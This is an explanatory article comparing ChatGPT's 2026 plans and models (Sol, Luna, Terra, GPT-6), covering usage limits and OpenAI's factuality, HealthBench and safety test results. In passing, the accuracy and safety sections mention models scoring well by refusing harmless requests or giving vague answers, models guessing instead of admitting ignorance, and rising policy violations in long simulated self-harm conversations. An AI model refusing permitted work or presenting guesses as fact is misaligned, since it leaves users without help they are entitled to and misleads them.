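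Go and Plus subscribers could send 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours. After that, ChatGPT moved them to the smaller fallback model until the limit reset. Few people typing by hand would reach the limit, since it takes a message every 68 seconds for three hours. Even before August, therefore, Plus offered no more quick answers than Go.

The August update removed the usage limit for Free and Go, though safeguards against abuse remain. OpenAI's terms define abuse to include extracting data automatically, sharing an account and reselling access, but the company hasn't said how much use would trigger a restriction. According to Engadget, adding a file still counts against a separate limit, so a Free user who attaches a lease and presses Think can reach that limit.

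OpenAI did not publish a cap on Plus and Pro use of Sol in August. In its announcement, it promised unlimited text only to Free and Go users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, published a day later, reports no change to subscribers' limits. The old cap of 160 messages may have carried over to Sol at Instant, or OpenAI may have dropped it without announcing it.

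The cap on Instant conversations had gone by late November. An OpenAI spokesperson said then that they would remain unlimited, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. "Remain" suggests that the change came earlier, but the date is unclear. OpenAI had a reason to keep some limit, since Sol's list price for developers is five times Luna's, but it would have been odd to limit quick answers for people paying $20 and not for people paying nothing.

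The higher thinking levels had a limit. OpenAI writes on its help page that thinking limits "depend on your plan", but it gives no number for Plus or Pro. People deciding whether to subscribe therefore can't learn there how many answers at High the plan includes, which matters more to them than the cap on Instant.

### How long a conversation can get

Apart from any limit on messages, every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, which a long conversation can exceed. In June, the window for GPT-5.5 Instant was 16,000 tokens on Free, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, according to OpenAI's help page. On its pricing page from the same month, OpenAI gives a different figure for Free, 27,000 tokens, and estimates that about 12 pages of a user's own text will fit.

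OpenAI gave no new figures with the August announcement. If the old proportions still held, a Free user could send messages all day, but the start of a long conversation would drop out of Luna's context window sooner than out of Sol's on Plus. Someone who pastes in a long report and asks about its first chapter an hour later might notice this more than any difference in message limits.

Go subscribers may also have lost access to a context window of 256,000 tokens. In June, OpenAI gave that window to anyone on a paid plan who manually selected Thinking, and it counted Go as a paid plan. It hasn't said how large Luna's context window is when a Go subscriber presses Think.

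### Where Terra went

Terra is the GPT-5.6 model in Codex on Free and Go, and one of three choices in Work and Codex on Plus and Pro. It isn't available in Chat, so a user on the free plan gets a larger model for writing a program in Codex than for asking about a medical bill in Chat.

It's less clear which model Free and Go users get if they open Work on a computer. OpenAI offered them Terra there in July, but its later help page lists Terra for them only in Codex.

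A subscriber who already has Sol might choose Terra to make an allowance last longer. OpenAI doesn't give comparable figures for Plus on its general help page, but its *ChatGPT Business models and limits* has estimates from October for a Standard seat, the cheaper of the two kinds organisations can buy. A Standard user can send about 10 to 100 messages with GPT-5.6 Sol in five hours, 25 to 200 with Terra, or 250 to 2,000 with Luna. The ranges are wide because a long task uses far more of the allowance than a short one.

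Terra therefore lasts at least twice as long as Sol, which is consistent with its list price being half of Sol's. Luna lasts 20 to 25 times as long as Sol, although its list price is a fifth of Sol's, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the ratios differ. The figures cover tasks that run on the user's own computer, and Plus and Pro may have different totals.

### What subscribers gained in August, and what they already had

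For subscribers, the August update changed only Chat. It added a slider, which The Decoder noted Work already had. Subscribers already had Sol at Medium and High, Work, the three Codex models and no ads before August. OpenAI announced no increase in their limits for uploads, images, deep research or Work.

On the same day, Free users gained more additional usage than paying users did. A Free user who used to run out of messages every afternoon could now continue chatting. A Plus subscriber who mostly used High would have noticed at most a change in style.

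Plus also has smaller advantages that may matter more than the choice of model to some people:

- Since 15 July, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to write 5,000 characters of custom instructions, the standing notes that tell ChatGPT how to answer. The previous limit was 1,500.
- They can build and publish small websites with a feature called Sites, which OpenAI doesn't offer on Free or Go.
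- Since 25 August, they have been able to let Work use some websites that require a login, for example to book an appointment or look up the cost of an X-ray through an insurer.

OpenAI sometimes extends features from more expensive plans to cheaper ones. On the same day in August, it gave Free users scheduled tasks, which run automatically at a set time. Free users can have up to three active tasks, each running no more than once a day. Free and Go users still can't create tasks triggered by events in other apps, such as an email arriving.

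### What Go still buys

OpenAI puts no number on the extra uploads, images and memory that Go still offers over Free. Go doesn't remove advertising, which Plus does.

In August, Go also had a better voice model than Free: subscribers got the full GPT-Live-1, while Free users got the mini version. About a month later, on 9 September, OpenAI moved Go to the mini model, with up to three hours of use a day. Go may still include more voice time than Free, but the September notice includes no figure for Free.

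Go may also include two features added later. Since 6 October, people with "paid ChatGPT subscriptions" have been able to upload audio files for transcription, and this should include Go subscribers. On 10 September, OpenAI announced that users could browse their Dropbox, Box and SharePoint files inside ChatGPT. It listed Go among the plans in one paragraph of the announcement but omitted it from the next, so Go subscribers would have to check their own accounts.

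A person who only types questions has little reason to pay $8 for Go. It makes more sense for someone who often photographs homework, uploads documents or makes pictures, and keeps running into the free limits. OpenAI doesn't publish those limits, so the practical test is to use Free until one of them gets in the way. For someone who wants better answers to difficult questions, Plus is worth considering instead of Go.

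### What Pro adds to Plus

Pro adds Extra High and Sol Pro in Chat, along with much higher limits on what Plus includes. In June, OpenAI advertised Pro with five or twenty times the usage of Plus, depending on the version, and unlimited uploads and images. The higher limits are probably worth more to most Pro subscribers than the extra thinking levels, particularly if they write software all day.

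The Pro plan does not include unlimited use of Pro models, although the shared name may suggest it. "Pro" is the name of a plan, a thinking level and a type of model. OpenAI gave no numerical limit for Sol Pro in August, and the rules became more complicated after GPT-6 Pro arrived in the autumn as a newer alternative.

On the $100 version, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one weekly allowance, so switching between them doesn't provide more messages. On the $200 version, GPT-6 Pro has a weekly limit, Sol Pro has a daily limit, and the two also share a combined daily allowance. A subscriber who reaches the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit drops to GPT-5.6 at Medium, but can manually select Sol Pro and continue at the highest level until either daily allowance runs out.

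OpenAI doesn't publish the size of any of these allowances on its help page, although it does for organisations. In October, a Standard Business seat included 15 Pro-model messages a month and a Premium seat included 50 a week. These numbers don't apply to the Pro plan, but they show that OpenAI tightly limits its most expensive answers, even for customers who pay by the seat.

### The plans in December 2026

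Several rows of the August table had changed by 5 December.

| December 2026 | Free | Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model in Chat | Luna (5 Dec) | Luna (5 Dec) | GPT-6 Sol (7 Oct), moving to GPT-6.2 (5 Dec) | GPT-6 Sol (7 Oct), moving to GPT-6.2 (5 Dec) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat | No (5 Dec) | No (5 Dec) | Selectable (5 Dec) | Selectable (5 Dec) |
| Highest option in Chat | Think, with Luna (5 Dec) | Think, with Luna (5 Dec) | High (5 Dec) | GPT-6 Pro (5 Dec) |
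| Instant text chats | Unlimited (5 Dec) | Unlimited (5 Dec) | Unlimited (26 Nov) | Unlimited (26 Nov) |
| Voice per day | Mini model, no figure (8 Jul) | Up to 3 hours, mini model (9 Sep) | Up to 3 hours, full model (9 Sep) | Up to 15 hours at $100, unlimited at $200 (9 Sep) |
| GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex | Not listed (5 Dec) | Not listed (5 Dec) | Yes (5 Dec) | Yes (5 Dec) |
| Dots, OpenAI's personal agents | Not listed (2 Dec) | Not listed (2 Dec) | Yes (2 Dec) | Yes (29 Sep) |

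GPT-6 began to replace GPT-5.6 in paid Chat on 7 October. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-6 Sol replaced the older model at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High. It can add charts, calculators and other interactive elements to an answer, and start replying while it is still working. Subscribers who had left the model menu on "Latest" switched to GPT-6 Sol automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it.

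OpenAI then began to replace GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 in the same way. The August version of Sol was the default for subscribers for about two months and then became an option, which OpenAI plans to remove on 23 December. The removal also affects Pro, because in early December the $200 version still used GPT-5.6 for people who had used up their GPT-6 Pro allowance.

Free and Go users stayed on a model called Luna, but OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which version. OpenAI wrote in its 7 October release notes that both plans would start to receive GPT-6 Luna the next day. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, and Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, reported the same expansion. Yet on 5 December, OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go.

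The release notes are probably right, because they record a specific change and its date, while the help page still contains other wording from August. But OpenAI edited the help page in early December to add GPT-6.2, so a slow or interrupted rollout is also possible. In either case, Free and Go users have the smallest model of a generation and Plus and Pro subscribers have a larger one, as they did in August.

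Plus subscribers also gained GPT-6 Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Pro, but only in Work and Codex. Using it in Chat requires Pro. A Plus subscriber with a very hard problem may therefore do better to use Work than Chat.

That route may start to use up more of a subscriber's allowance. Chat and Work used to have separate limits, but in late November OpenAI began merging them for a small group of Pro subscribers. It plans to extend the change in December. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI fusionne ChatGPT et Work autour d'un quota commun de tokens* lists Plus, Pro and Business as the plans affected. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* that OpenAI measures the shared allowance in tokens, and that stronger models and harder tasks use it up faster.

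OpenAI expects most people to reach their limits no more often than before, but says a few heavy users will run out sooner. Instant answers don't count towards the shared allowance and remain available after it runs out. Subscribers who spend a morning asking questions at High could have less left for a long task in Work that afternoon. Those who only ask questions or only use Work might get more use than before, depending on how large OpenAI makes the allowance.

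Pro's allowances in Work and Codex fell and then rose again in the autumn. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* on 29 September that OpenAI would halve usage on the $200 version from 30 October. OpenAI cancelled the cut a day before it was due. It restored the higher allowance to people who had joined on the lower one, and doubled Work and Codex usage on the $100 and $500 versions.

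The newest difference between the plans is dots, agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and runs on GPT-6 Astra. It might watch apartment listings for someone, or notice a price drop on a television they bought and prepare a refund request for their approval. OpenAI launched dots for Pro subscribers on 29 September, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

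On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and lifted the regional restriction, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. This lowered the minimum price of getting a dot from $100 a month to $20. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI cited improved efficiency. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that Plus and Pro subscribers could also start using a redesigned mobile app. The expansion didn't include Free or Go, so Go subscribers would have to pay another $12 a month for a dot.

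## How much more accurate is Sol, and how far ahead of Luna is it?

In OpenAI's tests on difficult questions, August Sol's error rate was between about a third and two fifths of GPT-5.5 Instant's. Luna did almost as well as Sol on medical, legal and financial questions, but much worse on other factual ones. A Free user may therefore lose very little accuracy on a question about tax law, but rather more on one about, for example, the history of a railway company.

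OpenAI ran these tests itself, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

### How OpenAI counted errors

Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model presents a false statement as fact. In the August system card, OpenAI reports hallucinations on three sets of prompts:

- The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend on many facts.
- The user-flagged failures are conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
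- The high-stakes prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

Each model answered the prompts, and a separate language model with web access then looked for factual errors in the answers. From the results, OpenAI calculated the share of all claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) had already used the same three sets and the same two measures. It reported that GPT-5.5 Instant improved significantly on its predecessor, particularly on the high-stakes prompts, so Sol and Luna were being compared with a model that had recently become more accurate.

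| Prompt set | Luna compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | What OpenAI says it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | About 62% lower | About 68% lower | Responses with at least one factual error |
| Factuality-heavy | Roughly 30% lower | Roughly 60% lower | "Factual error rates" |
| User-flagged failures | Roughly 30% lower | Roughly 60% lower | "Factual error rates" |

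OpenAI specifies the measure for the high-stakes figures, which come from the announcement, but not for the others, which come from the system card. It plots the underlying rates in a chart but states only the reductions in the text. It also describes Sol's improvements as statistically significant and "more consistent" than Luna's, without saying which of Luna's improvements were significant.

### Why "68% fewer errors" is wrong

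OpenAI's high-stakes figure is the reduction in responses that contain at least one error, but some coverage reported it as a reduction in the number of errors. The day after the release, van Weelie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that Sol makes "about 68% fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 Instant, although the article gives OpenAI's wording further down.

OpenAI's 68% figure is compatible with almost no drop in the total number of mistakes. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant answers 100 questions and makes one mistake in each of 25 responses, while Sol answers the same questions and makes three mistakes in each of eight responses. Sol has 68% fewer responses with mistakes, but the total number of mistakes falls only from 25 to 24. This is an extreme case, and the real results are probably nothing like it.

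A shorter response also has fewer claims that could be false. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 33% for 20 claims and 18% for ten. Cutting the number of claims from 20 to ten would therefore reduce the share of responses with errors by about 45%, even if each claim were no more reliable.

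Sol's shorter answers probably explain only a small part of the result. On ordinary health questions, its responses were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. In the example above, going from 20 claims to 16 would reduce the share of faulty responses by about 17%, much less than 68%. OpenAI also reports substantial improvements "across the board", which should include the share of claims that are wrong. Making fewer claims doesn't lower that share by itself.

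In earlier tests, the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with at least one major error fell by different amounts, so one percentage can't be substituted for the other. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, said the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a drop of 47%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of 34%.

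The phrase "68% fewer errors" also leaves out that the figure is for difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's figure for the other two sets is roughly 60%.

### The gap between the paid and the free model

OpenAI measured both Sol and Luna against GPT-5.5 Instant on factual errors, so readers can work out the gap between the two by division. OpenAI doesn't state that gap in words.

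On high-stakes prompts, Sol's rate of faulty responses was 32% of the old model's and Luna's was 38%, so Sol's rate was about 16% lower than Luna's. On the other two sets, Sol's error rate was about 40% of the old model's and Luna's was about 70%, so Sol's was about 43% lower than Luna's.

The example below illustrates the difference using an assumed starting rate of 20%, chosen because it is a round number. For simplicity, it treats all the figures as shares of responses.

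| Prompt set | GPT-5.5 Instant (assumed) | Luna | Sol | Difference between Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 20% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Factuality-heavy and user-flagged | 20% | 14% | 8% | 6 percentage points |

Under this assumption, someone who paid for Sol would avoid one faulty response in about every 83 high-stakes questions and one in about every 17 questions of the other kinds. If the true starting rate were 10%, the differences between Sol's and Luna's rates would be half as large, but Sol's rate would still be 16% lower on high-stakes questions and 43% lower on the others.

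These percentages are inexact because of rounding. If OpenAI rounded 68% and 62% to the nearest whole number, Sol's advantage on high-stakes prompts could be from 13% to 18%. The figures for the other sets, "roughly 60%" and "roughly 30%", are less precise. If each could be off by five points in either direction, Sol's advantage on those sets could be from 31% to 53%.

The larger problem is that the two results may use different measures. The 16% figure is for faulty responses, while the 43% figure may be for responses, claims, or some summary of both. OpenAI's system card reports a reduction on high-stakes prompts of "over 60%" for Luna and "roughly 60%" for Sol. Taken literally, these figures show no gap between the two models on those prompts.

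Chance could also account for much of the high-stakes gap. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used. If each model gave 1,000 responses and the assumed starting rate is right, the 1.2-point difference would be about as large as its standard error, so a repeat of the test could easily show no difference between the models. The 6-point difference would be more than four times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. Sol's advantage on general factual questions is much better supported than its advantage on medical, legal and financial ones.

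Oddly, the gap nearly closes on the questions where mistakes matter most. In the July system card, OpenAI reported that larger models tend to be more factually accurate than smaller ones, which fits the results on the other two sets. OpenAI may have concentrated on medicine, law and finance when it trained both models. Or the answers to such questions may often be in official guidance that a small model can look up, while less common facts depend more on what a model retained from training. OpenAI hasn't offered an explanation.

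### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI chose prompts that are likely to produce errors, and it warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. Choosing hard prompts is reasonable, since easy ones would show little difference between the models. But a 60% reduction on hard prompts doesn't guarantee the same reduction on easy ones. If both models almost always answer easy questions correctly, such as naming the capital of France, there is little room for improvement.

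The user-flagged set may also favour new models. It consists of conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake, so a different model can look better partly by making different mistakes. OpenAI doesn't say which models users complained about, but if many complaints concerned GPT-5.5 Instant, this set overstates the improvement. The effect is probably modest, because OpenAI reports similar reductions on the factuality-heavy set, which it didn't select this way. The bias should help Sol and Luna about equally, so it matters less for the gap between them.

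The grader is a language model that can check thousands of responses, which would be slow and expensive for doctors and lawyers, and it can look up facts on the web. It can still miss an error or mark a correct statement as wrong. Random mistakes would usually make the models look more alike than they are. Mistakes the grader shares with the model it is grading are more worrying. If Sol relies on an outdated web page about a tax allowance and the grader finds the same page, the error isn't counted. OpenAI doesn't name the grading model or report in the system card how often human experts agree with it.

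A count of errors also doesn't show how much a response got right. A model can avoid mistakes by being vague, leaving out the difficult part, or declining to answer. OpenAI published no measure of completeness for these prompts, so some of the improvement could come from caution. In the announcement, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Sol's better use of the sources it finds, especially when an answer depends on dates, numbers, rules or assumptions. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could search the web during the test.

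The baseline also matters. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort, but it compared July Sol with the full GPT-5.5 when testing on user-flagged failures. In that test, July Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors, though it repeated the flagged mistake significantly less often. *GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026) summarised the July results as an improvement for Sol, with Terra and Luna doing worse than GPT-5.5.

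A Plus subscriber who mostly used Instant could therefore expect a clear improvement in August. A subscriber who already chose Medium or High for factual questions had been using July Sol since 9 July and shouldn't expect a drop in errors close to 60%. OpenAI published no comparison of July Sol and August Sol on these prompts.

### What outside tests show

The closest outside evidence is *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) from Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the intelligence index, and it covers only the July versions. July Sol at maximum reasoning scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. It answered a few more questions correctly, but its hallucination rate rose.

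Those two results sound contradictory because "hallucination rate" has a special meaning here. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and declined questions. It shows how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

Suppose one model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 25 wrong and declines to answer 25. Of the 50 questions it didn't get right, it answered 25 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 50%. A second model gets 55 right, gets 27 wrong and declines 18. It answers more questions correctly, but its hallucination rate is 27 out of 45, or 60%. The overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the second model still scores higher, 28 to 25. July Sol differed from GPT-5.5 in the same direction.

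The Artificial Analysis test gives some reason for caution about OpenAI's August results, because July Sol was somewhat more likely than GPT-5.5 to guess, and OpenAI hasn't said whether August Sol is too. The test doesn't refute those results, because it used a different version, baseline and reasoning level, and it measured how well the model recalls facts, not how well it answers questions with the help of web pages. Artificial Analysis designed the test itself but wasn't fully independent, since it helped OpenAI evaluate the models before their release.

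No outside accuracy test of the August versions of Sol or Luna appears to exist. The July results on AA-Omniscience also can't be compared directly with current ones, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

### Health questions

OpenAI gives actual scores for health questions, which makes the three models easier to compare. The scores come from HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, which Artificial Analysis describes as 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. The topics range from emergency referrals to global health. A response earns points for meeting the criteria in its rubric, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were correct.

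HealthBench has three other versions. HealthBench Hard contains more difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask in their work.

The main figures below are adjusted for the length of the responses. The unadjusted score and the average length in characters follow in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna (August) | Sol (August) | Sol's lead over Luna |
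|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9; 1,922) | 53.3 (50.7; 1,567) | 55.0 (52.1; 1,514) | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3; 1,794) | 28.7 (24.9; 1,523) | 31.4 (27.1; 1,450) | 2.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6; 1,919) | 94.8 (94.6; 1,553) | 95.5 (95.3; 1,511) | 0.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7; 2,775) | 44.1 (46.8; 2,920) | 54.0 (56.6; 2,894) | 9.9 |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a long response has more chances to meet the criteria, even if the extra text is of little use. To estimate the size of this effect, it ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer ones lose points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter ones gain points at the same rate. The adjustment per 500 characters is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard, 2.99 on the original HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench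 Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

On HealthBench Professional, Sol's responses averaged 2,894 characters, which is 894 over the 2,000-character threshold. Subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters over the threshold lowers its score from 56.6 to 54.0, the figure OpenAI reports. The same calculation also gives the published scores for the other two models.

On ordinary HealthBench, Sol scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant with the length adjustment and 1.2 points higher without it, so two thirds of the adjusted gain comes from writing shorter answers. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved "on every evaluation" is true only of the adjusted scores. Without the adjustment, Luna scored 0.2 points lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench and the same on HealthBench Consensus.

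Whether the adjusted score is better depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know if a cough needs a doctor probably benefits from a shorter answer that covers nearly as much. But the adjustment assumes that length has the same average effect for every model, and it adds points for brevity even when a short answer leaves out something useful. The unadjusted scores suggest that Luna answered everyday health questions about as well as the model it replaced, in fewer words.

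Adjusting for answer length barely changes Sol's lead over Luna, because their answers were similarly long. The lead is 9.9 points with the adjustment and 9.8 without it on HealthBench Professional, and 1.7 and 1.4 points on HealthBench.

There are at least two possible reasons why those two leads differ so much. The first is the test itself. OpenAI wrote in the July system card that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, a level above which it can't reliably tell them apart. The scores support this. GPT-5, then nearly a year old, scored 57.7, and July Sol scored 57.0. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for the strongest models because gains on it have better predicted gains on OpenAI's other internal tests.

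The other explanation is that clinicians' tasks may need more specialised knowledge than a small model has, while most patients' questions don't. If so, the 1.7-point lead fairly describes what a typical user would notice, and the 9.9-point lead applies mainly to doctors and nurses. Both explanations are probably partly right. A patient with a complicated history may ask something closer to a clinician's question, so the 1.7-point lead may understate the difference for them.

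Luna nearly matched Sol on high-stakes prompts in the factuality test but trailed it on HealthBench Professional. The factuality test counted false statements, while HealthBench also gives credit for including necessary information. A model asked about stopping a blood thinner before surgery could write nothing false and still omit the patient's kidney function. Luna may make only a few more errors than Sol in medicine but leave out more of what a clinician needs.

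Another weakness of the health comparison is that its scores for GPT-5.5 Instant almost certainly describe the model at launch, before the June revision that Sol and Luna replaced. The scores are identical to those OpenAI published in May, down to the average number of characters. If the June revision changed the model's health answers, the improvement users saw in August was larger or smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI doesn't specify which revision it used for the factuality test.

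### Sol at Instant against Luna with Think

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of Luna using more reasoning and Sol using little reasoning. This is the comparison that matters to Free users, who can press Think, and to the many Plus subscribers who leave the slider on Instant.

OpenAI doesn't say which reasoning setting it used for the factuality and health tests. According to the system card, it ran safety tests at the lowest setting and capability assessments at the highest, but it could have classified the factuality and health tests as either.

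The health scores suggest that August Sol was tested at the lowest setting. It scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, while July Sol had scored 60.5. OpenAI describes the two as similar in capability, so a gap that large would be unlikely if August Sol had been tested at full effort. The comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant also makes most sense if all the models were giving quick answers.

If so, the gap in the August tests is the gap between two quick answers, and more reasoning may narrow it. The July versions were closer together on all four health tests, probably because OpenAI let them reason for longer:

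| Test | Sol's lead over Luna, July versions | Sol's lead over Luna, August versions |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 4.8 | 9.9 |

July Luna scored 55.7 on HealthBench Professional, slightly above August Sol's 54.0. Luna with Think might therefore match Sol at Instant on medical questions, which would fit the general intelligence scores. The evidence is indirect, because August Luna is a different model from July Luna, and OpenAI hasn't said which thinking level it used for the July health scores.

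A subscriber can also move the slider up, and Sol would then probably regain its lead. Based on the July scores, it would lead by about five points on clinicians' questions and about one point on the general health test.

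## Did the new models pass OpenAI's safety tests?

Sol and Luna did about as well as GPT-5.5 Instant on most of OpenAI's safety tests. Both did worse in simulated long conversations about self-harm, and Sol also did worse on sexual and gory content. It's hard to say whether that counts as a pass, because OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for these tests but doesn't publish it.

### How the tests work

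For its main content tests, OpenAI takes difficult examples from real ChatGPT conversations, has each model respond, and checks the responses against its content policy. It reports the share of responses that don't break the policy as a score called not_unsafe, so 0.95 means that five responses in every 100 broke it. As in the factuality tests, another language model does the grading, according to OpenAI's 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card.

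These scores are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. For a forecast in the July system card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from July Sol, and counted the violations. It predicted that about 0.07% of Sol's replies would break the rules on sexual content. On the difficult test prompts, the same model broke them 5.2% of the time, about 75 times as often. OpenAI didn't publish a forecast for the August version.

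Because OpenAI ran these tests at the lowest thinking level, they don't show how Sol responds at High. OpenAI also switched off its outer safeguards, such as the filters that check conversations for harmful content, so the tests measure how the model behaves by itself. These filters are on for users and should stop some of the bad responses.

A model can also get a high score by refusing too much. OpenAI published no figures in August on how often Sol and Luna turn down harmless requests.

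### Sexual content and gore

The fairest comparison is with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which people were using until the update.

| Difficult prompts, not_unsafe | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
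| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the June model except on gore and sexual content. On sexual content, the share of responses that broke the policy rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. To address this, OpenAI uses an extra filter outside the model that is meant to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, but it doesn't say how much the filter catches.

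OpenAI doesn't mention a similar gore filter for adults. The decline on gore is less worrying than it may sound because OpenAI defines the category narrowly, as graphic or gratuitously gory content. Help with committing violence is a separate category, in which Sol scored about the same as before.

OpenAI also says Luna's results were comparable except on gore, where its score went up. A reader could easily mistake this for a decline, because the same paragraph discusses Sol's lower scores. On these tests, Luna, the free model, did better than Sol, the paid one, on both of Sol's weak points.

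Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category has, but all three extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts. If that is the number, Sol's drop from 0.943 to 0.906 is a difference of two responses.

OpenAI also tested requests that combine text with an image:

| Image and text, not_unsafe | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
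|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Extremism | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.994 |

On the image tests, all eight of the new models' scores are below the June model's. None of the gaps is large, but together they suggest the new models may be slightly weaker with images. OpenAI describes Sol as on par with the June model on these tests and reports a minor decline for Luna on extremism.

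### Long conversations about self-harm

The most serious result comes from a different kind of test, in which an adversarial simulated user talks with the model over many turns and reacts to what it writes. OpenAI grades every reply instead of only the last one. The test can reveal a model that responds safely at first but unsafely later in the conversation.

| Simulated conversations, not_unsafe | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
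|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

On self-harm, 3.3% of the June model's replies broke the policy, compared with 9.9% of Sol's and 8.9% of Luna's. OpenAI calls Sol's increase statistically significant. It doesn't comment on Luna's, although the increase is almost as large and Luna is the default for everyone on the free plan.

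The three models score nearly the same on the ordinary self-harm prompts, where OpenAI grades only the final response. The weakness therefore seems to appear mainly in long conversations where the user keeps pushing.

The June model was also unusually good. The May version had scored 0.852, and the two models before it scored 0.839 and 0.816, so Sol and Luna still score higher than any model ChatGPT used for quick answers before 24 June. They lost roughly half of the improvement made six weeks earlier. But OpenAI had shown in June that a model could do better, and people using that model in early August were given one that scored lower on this measure.

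Subscribers who were already using July Sol at the higher thinking levels may have seen no decline. July Sol scored 0.856 on the same kind of test in the July card, and July Luna scored 0.905. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because it changes its tests and graders, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI addressed the self-harm result in the system card, writing that it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments. Such experiments normally involve trying a new model with some real users before a full release. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

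Both results could be correct. Most real users are less persistent than the simulated ones, and the outer safeguards may have been on during the experiments. ChatGPT can also switch to a different thinking level for safety reasons, so a person in distress may not get the kind of quick answer that OpenAI tested.

But the experiments may also have been too small to show a problem, because conversations like these are rare. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Self-harm may come up more often, but if it were equally rare, a million messages would include only about 100 relevant ones.

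Suppose the old model breaks the policy in 0.1% of relevant replies and the new one in 0.3%, the same threefold increase as in the simulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, OpenAI would need about 8,000 relevant replies from each model, which would take about 80 million messages per model. With a billion weekly users, OpenAI can collect that many, but it hasn't said whether it did.

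To judge the reply, outsiders would need to know:

- how many relevant conversations the experiments included
- how OpenAI identified undesirable responses
- whether the outer safeguards were on
- whether the experiments covered Luna as well as Sol
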